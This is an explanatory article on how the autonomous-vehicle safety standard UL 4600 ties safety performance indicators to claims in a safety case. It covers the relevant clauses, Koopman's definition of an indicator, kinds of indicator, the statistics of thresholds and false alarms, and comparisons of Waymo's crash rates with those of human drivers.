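# How UL 4600 ties safety performance indicators to safety case claims, and how the link is assessed

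## Safety cases, UL 4600 and the need for field measurement

UL 4600 is an American standard for judging whether a vehicle is safe enough to drive itself without human supervision. Underwriters Laboratories, a non-profit standards body, published the first edition in April 2020. Its standards arm is now called UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE). The standard applies chiefly to self-driving cars and trucks, though UL's *Intent and key principles* also mentions mining and farm machines and small drones.

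A company that follows UL 4600 writes a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Once the vehicle is on the road, the company keeps testing that argument with safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show a claim in the safety case to be false. How far the argument can be trusted after launch depends on how well the indicators test its claims and on who checks that they do.

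### Claims, arguments and evidence

Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon University engineer who wrote the original proposal for UL 4600, explains safety cases with an example in the slides of *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* (2021). The claim, which states a property of the system, is "System avoids pedestrians". The argument gives the reason for believing the claim, here that the vehicle detects people and manoeuvres to avoid them. The evidence consists of tests, analyses and simulations.

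The argument is too coarse to check, so Koopman splits it into smaller claims, each with its own evidence: the vehicle detects pedestrians, it manoeuvres around the pedestrians it has detected, and it stops if it cannot manoeuvre. A trial of the detection software on recorded street scenes would help test the first claim, and a braking test on a closed track would help test the last. The manoeuvring claim depends on the detection claim because it covers only detected pedestrians. If the software misses someone, good steering and brakes do not help.

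A full safety case repeats this on a much larger scale. ULSE, writing in 2026 about autonomous trucks, expects the case for a whole fleet to answer thousands of questions, such as what happens when mud covers a sensor. For each question, the developer explains how the perception, braking or fallback systems respond, what timing it assumes, which tests or field data support the answer, and what risk remains.

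Arguments of this kind are usually inductive, meaning that true premises make the conclusion more likely but do not guarantee it. The common definitions of a safety case differ in how clearly they reflect this. ULSE's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as providing a "compelling, comprehensive and valid claim" of safety, which sounds as if the argument has already succeeded. Koopman's *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (2025) is more guarded. It describes the argument as "intended to justify" that the system is acceptably safe, which allows for the possibility that the argument fails.

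### What the standard covers

UL 4600 assesses an "item", which is the vehicle plus everything else its safety depends on, such as maintenance, road infrastructure or a cloud-based route-planning service. UL's *Standard for Safety Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the scope text of the third edition, shows how broad the scope is with the example of a vehicle entering an open field used as overflow parking for an event, with no lane markings or attendants, and with cows and hay bales scattered about. If the developer designed the vehicle to operate in such a place, its safety case has to cover those conditions.

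UL 4600 does not cover the effectiveness of human supervision. If a vehicle that should never hand control to its passenger does so with three seconds' warning, the standard covers the wrongful handover, but not whether three seconds is long enough to take over or whether the passenger can drive. For the same reason, a developer cannot use the standard to show that a remote driver makes the system safe.

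UL 4600 is a set of numbered requirements, called clauses, each followed by points that the safety case should address, called prompt elements. Each prompt element is graded as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. Koopman told Mobility Engineering, for *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, that the prompt elements amount to a long list of "Did you think of that?" items. They range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre treads on fresh black tarmac. A developer may skip those that do not matter for its vehicle. It may also have to add some, because UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptably complete safety case.

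Under UL 4600, the developer must argue, from a mix of analysis, simulation, track tests and road tests, that the vehicle is safe enough, according to *UL 4600 Edition 3 Updates Incorporate Autonomous Trucking* (UL Solutions, 2023). The press release for the first edition (UL, 2020) states that the standard defines no pass/fail criteria for safety, sets no acceptable level of risk and mandates no particular technology. It does not require lidar, the laser-based sensor that many self-driving cars carry, or a fixed number of test miles.

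UL 4600 supplies "assessment criteria to determine the acceptability of a safety case" (UL, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, 2020). Koopman made the same point to Mobility Engineering: "We're not standardizing the product. We're standardizing the safety case."

This was a sensible choice in 2020, when the industry had not settled on sensors, software or test methods, and a rule that named any of them would have become outdated. The drawback is that two companies can both conform while accepting quite different amounts of risk, since the scope text leaves the question of how much risk society should accept to law and policy. The meaning of "acceptable" is also disputed. Carmakers commonly define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, the phrase in ISO 26262, the main international standard on failures of vehicle electronics. In slides from 2025, Koopman objects that this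 is too low a standard, roughly "not dangerous enough to be recalled", and compares it to calling food edible because it contains no poison. In slides from 2024, Koopman offers a stricter reading, in which a system is acceptable when a safety case shows that it meets all of its safety constraints, though someone still has to choose those constraints.

UL 4600 supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 rather than replacing them. ISO 26262 covers hardware and software faults, while ISO 21448 covers functions that fall short even when nothing has broken, such as a camera that sees poorly in low sun. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes the two as insufficient for vehicles at the higher levels of automation, partly because machine-learning software behaves probabilistically. A developer can cite conformance with either standard as evidence in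 a UL 4600 safety case.

### Who wrote it and who votes on it

The project began at an Underwriters Laboratories event on 26 April 2018, about a month after a prototype Uber self-driving car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Mike Wagner, chief executive of Edge Case Research, a Pittsburgh company that sells safety services to makers of autonomous systems, gave a talk there. Afterwards Deborah Prince, who managed standards programmes at Underwriters Laboratories, approached him about developing a standard. Koopman, then Edge Case Research's chief technology officer, became the lead technical contributor. A first draft followed in March 2019 (ULSE, *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders*, 2023), and a version was ready for the vote by December. UL allowed that version, which is nearly identical to the first edition, to be released publicly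 (UL, 2019).

A panel of 31 experts approved the text after receiving hundreds of comments. Its members came from developers (Argo AI, Aurora, Uber), a carmaker (Nissan), an insurer (Liberty Mutual), a consumer group (the Center for Auto Safety), the US Department of Transportation and several universities. Koopman describes himself in his *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (last updated in September 2021) as a principal contributor and voting member with no other formal tie to Underwriters Laboratories.

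Several of these people had a stake in the outcome. Edge Case Research stood to benefit if safety cases became the accepted method, and the developers were voting on criteria for their own products. UL Solutions, a separate for-profit company that sells assessments against UL standards, also had a seat, although no developer has to hire it. ULSE's voting rules are meant to limit the influence of such interests. Under its accredited procedures, ULSE (2025) sorts voters into categories such as producers, regulators, consumers and testing organisations, caps each category at half of the votes and aims for a third. A company normally gets one vote. A consultant with many kinds of client counts as "general interest" but must abstain on any issue for which a client has hired them.

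The committee now has nearly 40 voting members, and anyone may propose changes or comment on proposals. ULSE no longer issues formal interpretations of its standards, so if a developer and an assessor read a clause differently, they can propose clearer wording but cannot get a ruling on what the current wording means.

Seven task groups worked on the second edition, which appeared on 15 March 2022. Koopman's *ANSI/UL 4600 Version 2 (2022)* lists the main changes as including a tidier account of how to structure a safety case and a more substantive role for the independent assessor. ULSE's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published* also lists new requirements on sensors, object tracking and getting in and out of the vehicle safely. ULSE had been preparing a separate standard for autonomous trucks, but dropped the plan when panel members concluded that trucks and cars did not differ enough to need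 two documents. The third edition, published on 17 March 2023, extended UL 4600 to trucks. It also covers what a vehicle should do after a crash and defines one preferred form of safety performance indicator more precisely.

The third edition was still current in 2026. The American National Standards Institute's web store marks it "Most recent", and neither the store nor ULSE's pages mention a fourth. In 2021 Koopman expected an update every year or two, so revisions have come more slowly than planned.

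ULSE's *Autonomous Vehicles* states that the United States has no mandatory federal rules specific to these vehicles and that companies adopt UL 4600 voluntarily. A ULSE article on self-driving cars adds that companies may treat the standard as guidance rather than as a certification programme; Waymo and Aurora both refer to UL 4600 in their published safety documents.

A US bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require makers of autonomous trucks to show in a safety case that each truck is at least as safe as one without the automation. This would set the risk level that UL 4600 leaves open. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the United Nations rules of June 2026, which take effect in January 2027, require audited safety governance and continuous monitoring.

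### How a safety case becomes false

A developer writes most of its safety case before the vehicle has carried many passengers, so the case rests on assumptions about the world, some of which can be wrong from the first day. The scope text of UL 4600 uses snow as an example. A developer may exclude snow from the vehicle's operational design domain, meaning the places, times and conditions in which it is designed to drive itself, but the developer must still deal with snow that nobody forecast. The developer might argue that the vehicle can stop safely in its lane, and that snow is so rare in the chosen city that a few such stops add little risk. The second part of that argument depends on the weather, and it fails if the city gets three times the expected snow, even if every part of the vehicle works as designed.

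In another of the standard's examples, the developer excludes unpaved roads without lane markings and argues that its maps will keep the vehicles off them. The exclusion must also cover ordinary streets that have temporarily lost their markings during repaving but still carry traffic. The developer must argue that it will identify such streets quickly, and only a record of how long it actually takes can show whether it does.

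Other assumptions are true at launch but stop being true later. The standard requires developers to consider new types of object, new behaviour by road users and other changes in the environment over the vehicle's life. When people start riding a kind of scooter that is new to the detection software, the old test results for "detects pedestrians" are little evidence of how well it detects the riders. In an ordinary car, the driver notices that conditions have changed and slows down. Koopman's 2025 slides raise the question of who or what does this when there is no driver.

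The developer also keeps changing the software. An update that improves detection at night may make it worse in rain, and evidence from the previous version may no longer apply to the vehicle on the road. UL Solutions therefore reads the standard as requiring an argument for the initial vehicle and again for each software update.

More testing before launch would catch some of these problems, but even millions of test miles are too few for rare events. Koopman's 2021 slides list about 6 million test miles and 65,000 deployed miles for Waymo. ULSE gives a rate of 4.1 crashes per million miles for conventional vehicles. At that rate, human drivers would average about a quarter of one crash in 65,000 miles, so a crash-free record over that distance is almost no evidence of safety. The test miles are more informative, though early testing had a human safety driver aboard. Still, a hazard that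 occurs on average once in 10 million miles has about a 55 per cent chance of never appearing in 6 million, while a large fleet will encounter it repeatedly. Koopman concludes that brute force can deliver the first few "nines" of reliability (99 per cent, 99.9 per cent and so on) but not all of them.

Fleets have grown a great deal since 2021, and companies can now compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. But that comparison is possible only after the vehicles have driven enough miles, so it can't inform the decision to launch. Koopman therefore proposes that trust before launch should be based on engineering rigour, practicable validation, a strong safety culture, and a commitment to feed field experience back into the safety case to handle surprises.

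Leading indicators reveal problems before anyone is hurt, such as a vehicle passing too close to pedestrians more often than its developer predicted. Lagging indicators measure harm or incidents that have already occurred, such as collisions with pedestrians.

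## What the standard requires of safety performance indicators

Chapters 5 to 17 of UL 4600 set out what a safety case must contain. Chapter 16 covers metrics and safety performance indicators, and a few passages in other chapters also mention indicators. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) list these passages in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, using clause numbers from the third edition.

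Some clause numbers may differ in older editions. In *ANSI/UL 4600 Version 2*, Koopman reported that the second edition kept the structure of the first, with minor changes to the top-level requirements. UL's list of those changes includes revisions to chapters 5 and 6 but none to chapter 16. The free draft of December 2019 should therefore also cover indicators in chapter 16, but its clause numbers in chapters 5 and 6 may differ from those in the second edition.

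### What the grades oblige a developer to do

In UL 4600's numbering, 5.4.3 is a clause and 5.4.3.2 is a prompt element under it. A fifth number, as in 16.2.2.6.2, can mark a note.

Ratiu and colleagues list five grades: mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended and "pitfall". They do not define the grades, but the names suggest that a developer can never leave out a mandatory point, can leave out a required one only if it does not fit the vehicle, needs a good reason to skip a highly recommended one, and may treat a recommended one as advice. Unlike the other four, a pitfall is a known mistake that the developer should show it has avoided.

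UL's scope text for the third edition more generally requires the developer to consider all the prompt elements and argue that the risk is acceptable despite them. In one example, a fire has drawn a crowd into the street, hoses lie across the road, the traffic lights are out, and injured people are hailing driverless taxis to take them to urgent care. The developer may exclude fire scenes from the operational design domain instead of building a taxi that can complete those trips, but it must then argue that the exclusion itself creates no unacceptable risk. For instance, it might need to show that a taxi that comes upon a fire will stop clear of the hoses and fire engines.

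Koopman told Mobility Engineering that "you only have to do the stuff that matters". This is compatible with the scope text if "consider" means that the developer looks at every point and then does the work the relevant ones require.

Developers have less room to skip the prompt elements on indicators in chapter 16. They would have to argue that an element does not apply, which would be hard for any vehicle that carries the public. A developer can keep its vehicles out of snow, but it still needs to measure how they perform wherever they drive.

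### What counts as an indicator

The first edition (16.1.1.6.1) loosely defined indicators as performance metrics "specifically related to safety". In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, Koopman and Kane (2021) found this too general, because people were tempted to apply the name to metrics that had little to do with safety. They proposed defining an indicator as a measured quantity that "uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim in a safety case". According to Ratiu and colleagues, the third edition defines indicators in the same words.

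"Condition" is a verb here. The developer compares a measured value with a threshold, and the result supports the claim if the value meets the threshold. Otherwise, the developer has an SPI violation and must treat the claim as falsified. The value must be measured, so a theoretical calculation of how often a sensor should fail doesn't qualify.

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, built an indicator of this kind for the claim that a model for detecting traffic cones at motorway construction sites performs well enough. In tests before deployment, the model found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66 per cent. Herd and Heinemann then ran the software in a simulator, where a monitor calculated the share of nearby cones the model missed in each camera frame. A share above the threshold counted as a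 violation. The simulator supplied the true position of every cone, but on a real road the developer would need another reference, such as a second sensor or a later, closer view of the same cones.

Under the definition, a false indicator means the claim is false, but as Ratiu and colleagues point out, the claim may still be false when the indicator is true. For example, the cone monitor counts only cones within a set distance, so a model that misses every cone beyond that distance could fail its claim without causing a violation.

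UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk, so in practice the developer also chooses the threshold for each indicator. Koopman and Kane explain that no single figure could suit everyone, because whether a camera can safely miss 1 per cent of objects depends on what the vehicle's other sensors detect and where the vehicle drives.

Companies did not necessarily have to meet the tighter definition immediately. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* states that a developer may use an older edition during a reasonable transition period and still claim conformance. During that period, a safety case could conform with indicators that met only the looser definition.

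### Chapter 16, clause by clause

Ratiu and colleagues write that chapter 16 has eight clauses, but they list nine: 16.1.1, 16.2.1 to 16.2.5, and 16.3.1 to 16.3.3. According to UL's scope text for the first edition, the order of sections, clauses and prompt elements does not imply a sequence of work, so a company can start on the later clauses while it is still testing.

Section 16.1.1 requires the developer to incorporate safety performance indicators into the safety case. A company therefore cannot meet the requirement with a separate dashboard of safety statistics that its safety argument never mentions. Koopman and Kane add that, under UL 4600, anything related to safety belongs in the safety case. Under the first edition's loose definition, an indicator had to appear in the case but did not have to relate to any particular statement. The newer definition ties it to a specific claim.

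Clauses 16.2.1 to 16.2.5 of UL 4600 cover the definition of the indicators. Ratiu and colleagues describe these five clauses only as a group. In their own argument about indicators, they list aspects of the safety case that the indicators must cover. They trace these aspects to clauses of UL 4600 and let companies add others.

UL 4600 allows a wide range of metrics as safety performance indicators. Koopman and Kane include measures of product performance, design quality, process quality and how well staff follow operating procedures, so both defects per thousand lines of code and incidents per million kilometres can qualify. They contrast this with aviation, where the term covers only the operational phase and the activities of the safety management system. A developer following UL 4600 can therefore have working indicators before any vehicle carries a passenger.

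The most specific rule on the choice of indicators is the note at 16.2.2.6.2. According to Ratiu and colleagues, it bars developers from relying solely on lagging indicators, so they must also have leading ones.

A count of past harm is not enough for a new fleet because rare events may not appear in the first few million kilometres. Test miles are not enough before launch for the same reason. A leading indicator based on more frequent events, such as missed detections, could produce useful data within days.

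Ratiu and colleagues treat this note as binding, and "not acceptable" would be strange wording for optional advice. A developer might still argue that the note is only guidance, because notes in many standards explain the requirements without adding to them.

**16.3.1** covers collecting both violations and metric data. The developer needs both because a single event is often not enough to show whether a violation has occurred. Koopman and Kane note that if one vehicle has an incident of a type budgeted at one per 100 million kilometres, the safety case may still be sound. The developer has to look at the whole fleet's record, including the distance driven without incident, to judge whether the incident was the one allowed by the budget or part of a trend.

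Under the third edition's scope text, the developer must also consider faults in the functions that collect and process data, and field reports that are wrong, incomplete or biased. For example, a vehicle that loses its data connection in a severe crash might not report a crash that the indicator is meant to count, and the safety case should address that possibility. The same text leaves record retention to law and policy, so UL 4600 does not specify how long a company must keep its indicator data. An assessor examining a violation from several years earlier may find that the company has deleted the measurements.

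**16.3.2** covers improving the item in response to indicator data. The item includes everything the vehicle's safety depends on, so the remedy may be better maintenance or faster map updates, with no change to the driving software. Ratiu and colleagues also suggest restricting operation, from lowering speeds to grounding the fleet.

Koopman and Kane emphasise a different response, updating the safety argument. Sometimes that is enough, because the vehicle is safe and the original claim was careless. But a company that responded to every violation by weakening the claim would keep its documents consistent without changing the vehicle. Under Clause 16.3.2, the response also covers the item itself.

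**16.3.3** concerns using other data to validate the indicators and improve their predictive power. These data can include key performance indicators, which have no threshold tied to a claim. Koopman and Kane give the example of cornering smoothness, which a company normally measures for passenger comfort. They accept that rough cornering might also correlate with crashes, since both can result from sloppy control. If fleet data confirmed the correlation, the company could choose a threshold, tie it to a claim about vehicle control and use smoothness as a leading indicator.

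### Requirements in other chapters

Clause 5.4.3 concerns the validity of evidence about aspects of the item that are difficult to reproduce, and its prompt element 5.4.3.2 requires safety performance indicators for those aspects. Unlike a closed-track test, an encounter that combined low sun, spray from a lorry and a cyclist in dark clothing may not be repeatable if someone doubts the result. If the safety case relies on good performance in such conditions, the developer has to keep measuring performance in the field.

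Chapter 5 also highly recommends metrics for evaluating the company's safety culture (prompt element 5.6.1.3). Ratiu and colleagues use the term "metrics" here rather than "indicators", so a staff survey without a threshold might be enough.

Clause 6.5.1.3 highly recommends that the developer use leading metrics to estimate the risk that remains after mitigation. The developer should then compare those predictions with lagging metrics and recalibrate. Suppose a company assumes that one in every 1,000 close passes of a pedestrian will end in contact. After 6,000 close passes, it should expect about six contacts. If it has recorded 18, close passes are three times as dangerous as it assumed, and its threshold for them is probably too lenient. Lagging indicators are worth keeping even when the leading ones look good, because the developer can't check its predictions without a count of actual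 harm.

The comparison in 6.5.1.3 has a weaker grade than one might expect, since without some such check a leading indicator is only a guess about what precedes a crash. Clause 16.3.3 partly makes up for this by covering predictive power as a separate requirement. A developer with a good reason might skip the comparison, but it would still need some other way to test its leading indicators.

**9.1.4.6.3** is a note on configuration management, the practice of recording which version of each component is in use. According to Ratiu and colleagues, the developer must associate indicator data with the configuration item that produced it. Suppose half of a fleet runs the old software and half runs the new, and each half drives a million kilometres. The old version brakes hard without cause twice and the new version eight times. If the threshold is six per million kilometres, the pooled rate of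 five is within it, but the new version's rate of eight violates it.

**14.6.2.2** covers software updates. Clause 14.6.2 mandates that the developer mitigate the risks of updates, and this prompt element requires the developer, when analysing an update's effect on safety, to consider whether the indicators need updating too. A threshold can become wrong even if the component it applies to has not changed. For example, a camera that misses 1 per cent of pedestrians may be acceptable if a lidar detects nearly all of those the camera misses. If an update makes the vehicle depend more on the camera, 1 per cent may be too high, but an indicator with the old threshold would still show the camera's performance as acceptable.

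### Which way the link runs

Under the definition quoted from the third edition, a metric that doesn't condition a claim isn't a safety performance indicator, however useful it may be. Koopman and Kane draw this conclusion explicitly. Ratiu and colleagues, as well as Herd and Heinemann, describe every indicator as linked to a claim.

None of the clauses that Ratiu and colleagues list requires an indicator for every claim. They consider this infeasible because a safety case is so large that a developer can attach indicators to only a subset of its claims. Herd and Heinemann also attach indicators only "where relevant", but that is a step in their own method, not a rule of the standard.

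Herd and Heinemann report that, under UL 4600, an argument is valid only if evidence supports all its claims and that evidence rests on factual, objective data. The evidence can be an analysis or a test from before launch. For some claims, the developer also adds an indicator, so that later measurements can prove the claim wrong.

Koopman's pedestrian example shows how much freedom this leaves. A developer could attach a single indicator, the rate of collisions with pedestrians, to the main claim that the vehicle avoids pedestrians. This would link the indicator to a claim, but the developer would be relying on a lagging indicator alone, contrary to the note at 16.2.2.6.2. Adding an indicator for missed detections would solve that problem.

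The smaller claims about manoeuvring and stopping would still have no indicators of their own. If worn tyres made the vehicles stop late on wet roads, the developer might not find out until the collision rate rose. Whether UL 4600 permits this gap depends partly on 5.4.3.2. If the developer can reproduce the relevant conditions on a track, test results may be enough to support the stopping claim. If it cannot, the prompt element requires indicators. The developer initially decides which conditions are too difficult to reproduce.

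The developer also decides how many other claims to monitor and whether one indicator can serve several of them, which Herd and Heinemann allow in their method. A reader who only traces indicators to claims can easily miss these choices, because every indicator leads to a claim. Checking each claim for an indicator shows which claims have none. No clause in the list that Ratiu and colleagues give limits how many claims may lack an indicator.

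## Koopman's case for tying each indicator to a claim

Koopman assumes that any safety case may be wrong somewhere. The developer may have overlooked a reason why a claim could fail, or may rely on something that is less true on the road than it seemed during design. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, Koopman and Kane describe an indicator as a measurement that lets the developer notice such a mistake and repair the argument.

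The first edition required much less of an indicator, defining it as a performance metric related to safety. Koopman had gone beyond this before he and Kane published their definition in June 2021. In *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020), he wanted an indicator to trace directly to parts of the safety case, and in his slides of February 2021 he described indicators as monitoring the validity of its claims. The new definition made this expectation a condition and added the threshold.

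### From a number to an indicator

The metric can be a rate, such as maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs, or a property of one software version, such as how much of the code the automated tests cover. Koopman's 2021 slides also give driving examples, including how often the vehicle enters the buffer zone around a pedestrian and how long it spends too close to the vehicle ahead.

The definition requires a measured value because a calculated one would often test nothing. Suppose the designers calculate that a computer will crash once a year, and the safety case relies on that figure. If the developer could also use that figure as the metric, the indicator could never fail, because the developer would be comparing an assumption with itself.

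Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold. The threshold may be a single number or a complicated boundary, such as one that separates safe combinations of speed, distance and road grip from unsafe ones. Koopman and Kane set no limit on its complexity as long as the comparison comes out true or false. They also allow more than two results if the safety case uses a logic with more than two values.

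The last part, conditioning a claim, makes the answer matter to the safety argument. Koopman and Kane note that the answer can change over time, so an indicator may stay true for years and then turn false. A developer therefore can't rely on checking it once.

A metric with a threshold isn't a safety performance indicator unless the threshold is tied to a claim in the safety case. For example, a fleet operator may set a target of at most five hard stops per 1,000 kilometres because passengers complain above that level, but missing the target doesn't make any claim in the safety case false. If the safety case claims that drivers behind the vehicle have time to react when it brakes, the operator can work out how many hard stops that claim allows. The count of hard stops becomes a safety performance indicator when the operator compares it with that limit.

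Any measure that doesn't meet this definition is a key performance indicator (KPI). Koopman doesn't object to KPIs, which project managers use to track progress and product quality. His 2020 example is fuel economy, which is worth measuring but normally has little to do with safety. Some of the safety indicators he listed that year also don't meet the stricter 2021 definition. The number of collisions, for example, is only a metric until someone adds a threshold and a claim.

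Tying each indicator to a claim has two practical benefits. First, engineers must state which claim would be false if the number crossed a threshold, and set that threshold, before they see the result and anyone has a reason to explain a bad figure away. Second, when an indicator fails, the company knows which claims to re-examine. If missed detections exceed their threshold, the claim that the vehicle detects pedestrians is in doubt, and so is the claim about manoeuvring around them, which depends on it. A fall in a general safety score from 94 to 91 would not show which claims were affected.

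A developer that would rather not see a claim falsified also has an incentive to leave the threshold off and keep the number as a KPI. The definition doesn't prevent this, though the developer can't then call the number a safety performance indicator.

Ratiu and colleagues report that the third edition adopted the wording. It may not be the only definition, though, because UL's summary of the changes describes it as covering "one preferred form" of indicator. That phrase suggests that the standard still allows other forms, so a company might defend a looser indicator as permitted, even if not recommended.

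### Four kinds of indicator

In the December 2020 post, Koopman sorts the standard's indicators into four kinds. One kind covers whole-vehicle events. Among these, collisions, injuries and deaths are lagging indicators. Koopman treats near misses and traffic violations as partly leading, because it is "a pretty good bet" that a fleet with a great many of them will eventually have something worse. He does not offer a measured relationship between violations and crashes, which matters when people ask whether crash counts alone would be enough.

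Another kind of indicator measures whether the protections in the design work as well as the safety case assumes. In Koopman's example, a network is designed to lose one packet in a million to detected corruption, but in the field it loses one in ten. The vehicle may still drive normally because the software discards the bad packets, but at 100,000 times the expected rate of corruption, some bad packets are probably getting through undetected.

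Koopman also gives the example of a vehicle with two computers, so that one can take over if the other crashes. The safety case assumes that each crashes once a year, but one is actually crashing every ten minutes. A passenger could ride all day without noticing, because the other computer takes over each time.

Some arithmetic shows how much risk this hides, assuming that a crashed computer takes a minute to restart, the vehicle runs continuously and the two computers fail independently. If each computer fails once a year, both will be down together about once in 260,000 years. If one fails every ten minutes and the other still fails once a year, both will be down together about once in five years. In a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, the expected number of double failures rises from about one in 90 years to 600 a year. An indicator that counted single crashes would reveal the problem on the first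 day.

Perception software is harder to measure because a vehicle can't count the objects it failed to detect. Koopman proposes comparing redundant sensors. If a vehicle has three types of sensor and follows the majority, the developer can record how often one sensor disagrees with the other two. Suppose each sensor is wrong once in 1,000 observations. If their errors are independent, two will be wrong together about three times in a million. The rate will be much higher if all three have trouble detecting the same thing, such as a person in dark clothing at night. Koopman's slides therefore list the rate of correlated failures across sensors as a separate indicator.

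Another kind is surprises, which Koopman defines as things missing from the requirements or from the developer's picture of the world. They differ from ordinary bugs, where the developer knew what to build but built it wrongly. Typical signs are an object that the software classifies with low confidence, or one that flickers between classes, such as cyclist and pedestrian. A rise in such events may mean that something new has appeared on the roads, even if the tracking software is still keeping the vehicle safe.

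In a companion post on surprise metrics, Koopman adapts a software engineering practice that is more than 40 years old. Engineers plot how many bugs each week of testing reveals and use the curve to estimate how many remain. A developer of self-driving cars can do the same with surprises and delay deployment until they are rare enough. For example, if there are no surprises in 100,000 hours, a standard statistical rule gives 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about one in 33,000 hours.

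The estimate depends on people looking for problems. Koopman would have staff investigate odd but harmless behaviour and check each event, because a disengagement (when the safety driver takes over or the software gives up control) may come from an ordinary bug and not count towards the estimate. The estimate also assumes that next month's roads will resemble last month's.

The remaining kind concerns recoveries. Safety cases often argue that if something breaks, the vehicle will respond safely, such as by pulling over. Koopman wants developers to measure how often the vehicle needs this fallback and how often it works. If the safety case assumes the fallback works 99 per cent of the time but it works only 90 per cent of the time, unsafe outcomes are ten times as common as expected. If the vehicle also needs the fallback five times as often as assumed, they are 50 times as common.

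In most of these examples, the vehicle arrives safely and nobody outside the company has anything to report. Such cases are Koopman's best argument for measuring claims deep inside the safety case. Redundancy is supposed to stop a fault from causing a crash, so in a well-designed vehicle the crash record is one of the last places a growing fault will appear.

### One incident per 100 million kilometres

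An indicator isn't quite the same as a safety monitor, the onboard software that stops the vehicle when something goes wrong. Koopman and Kane accept that some indicator violations may also trigger a shutdown. But a single vehicle can do nothing useful about many others, which may be visible only afterward in records from the whole fleet.

Their example is a budget of one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 2,000 vehicles covering about two million miles a week. At that pace, an average vehicle would need nearly 1,200 years to drive 100 million kilometres, so one vehicle's record can't show whether the fleet is within budget.

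Suppose the whole fleet has driven 300 million kilometres, over which three incidents are expected at the budgeted rate. Even if the true rate equals the budgeted rate, the count will often be two or five. The Poisson model is the usual way to describe such counts, and it assumes that incidents happen independently at a constant average rate. With three expected, the probability of exactly k incidents is e⁻³ × 3ᵏ / k!.

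In a fleet that is exactly on budget, four or more incidents occur by chance about 35 per cent of the time. A developer that set the threshold at the budget and treated a fourth incident as a violation would therefore reopen a sound safety case in about one period out of three. Eight or more incidents occur by chance only about 1.2 per cent of the time, so eight is much better evidence that the claim is false.

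A high threshold also has a drawback, because a fleet that is too dangerous will often stay below it. The table compares three possible rules for the same 300 million kilometres.

| Count treated as a violation | Chance of a violation if the true rate is on budget | Chance of a violation if the true rate is double the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 35% | 85% |
| 6 or more | 8% | 55% |
| 8 or more | 1.2% | 26% |

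Under the strictest standard of proof, a fleet twice as dangerous as its safety case allows would go undetected about three times out of four. The developer therefore needs a statistical rule as well as a budget. The rule has to set the distance over which incidents are counted, the number of incidents that triggers a violation, and how many false alarms and missed problems the company will accept. A budget of "one per 100 million kilometres" doesn't specify any of these. Koopman and Kane tell the developer to look for a trend of too many incidents, but they don't say how many are too many.

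Large safety cases are also more prone to false alarms because they have more indicators. A developer with 200 independent indicators, each with a 1.2 per cent chance of a false alarm per period, has a 91 per cent chance of at least one per period. Checking every week instead of once at the end raises the chance further. A company that ignores this will either investigate violations that did not happen or learn to dismiss real ones.

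More driving makes a doubled incident rate much easier to detect. Over 3 billion kilometres, the expected count at the budgeted rate is 30 incidents, and a threshold of 44 would give a false alarm about 1 per cent of the time while catching a doubled rate about 99 per cent of the time. But at two million miles a week, even 300 million kilometres takes 93 weeks, and the developer will have changed the software many times by then. For rare events, then, an indicator tied to a claim is no quicker than an ordinary crash statistic. Koopman's approach has an advantage for events that happen often enough to count within days or weeks.

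The arithmetic also shows that a "falsified" claim may still be true. Eight incidents make it unlikely, but not impossible, that the fleet is within budget. The developer decides in advance how much evidence is enough to treat the claim as false. This is sensible because waiting for certainty would mean waiting for more incidents to happen.

### The case for crash rates

Someone could accept this and still think crashes are better evidence. People want fewer deaths and injuries, and crash rates come close to measuring those directly. A leading indicator is useful only if it predicts harm, and most have no published proof that they do. The developer also chooses its own claims and thresholds, whereas an outsider can count crashes from mandatory reports without seeing the safety case.

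The fleets are now large enough for serious comparisons. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless vehicles with human drivers in the same areas and years. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers. They took crash data for the driverless vehicles from reports that companies must file with the federal government, and for human drivers from state databases of police reports.

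These two sources don't match, because companies have to report even trivial contacts that no ordinary driver would mention to the police. The researchers read the description of each driverless incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Across all the highly automated vehicles in the data, with or without a person supervising, they classed 22 per cent of crash involvements as reportable or possibly reportable. They then divided the number of crashes by the miles driven, using regional mileage from the Federal Highway Administration and Waymo.

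Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68 per cent below that of human drivers. Its vehicles rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often and were rear-ended 40 per cent less often. They were also unlikely to be the main contributor to a crash.

This is strong evidence from outside the company. The comparison may be biased against Waymo, because real drivers don't report every crash that a reasonable person would, so the human figure is probably too low. But the result depends on people's readings of short narratives, and some of the mileage data comes from Waymo. Teoh and colleagues limit their findings to the driverless vehicles they studied, and they expect the coding to become unworkable as the number of incidents grows.

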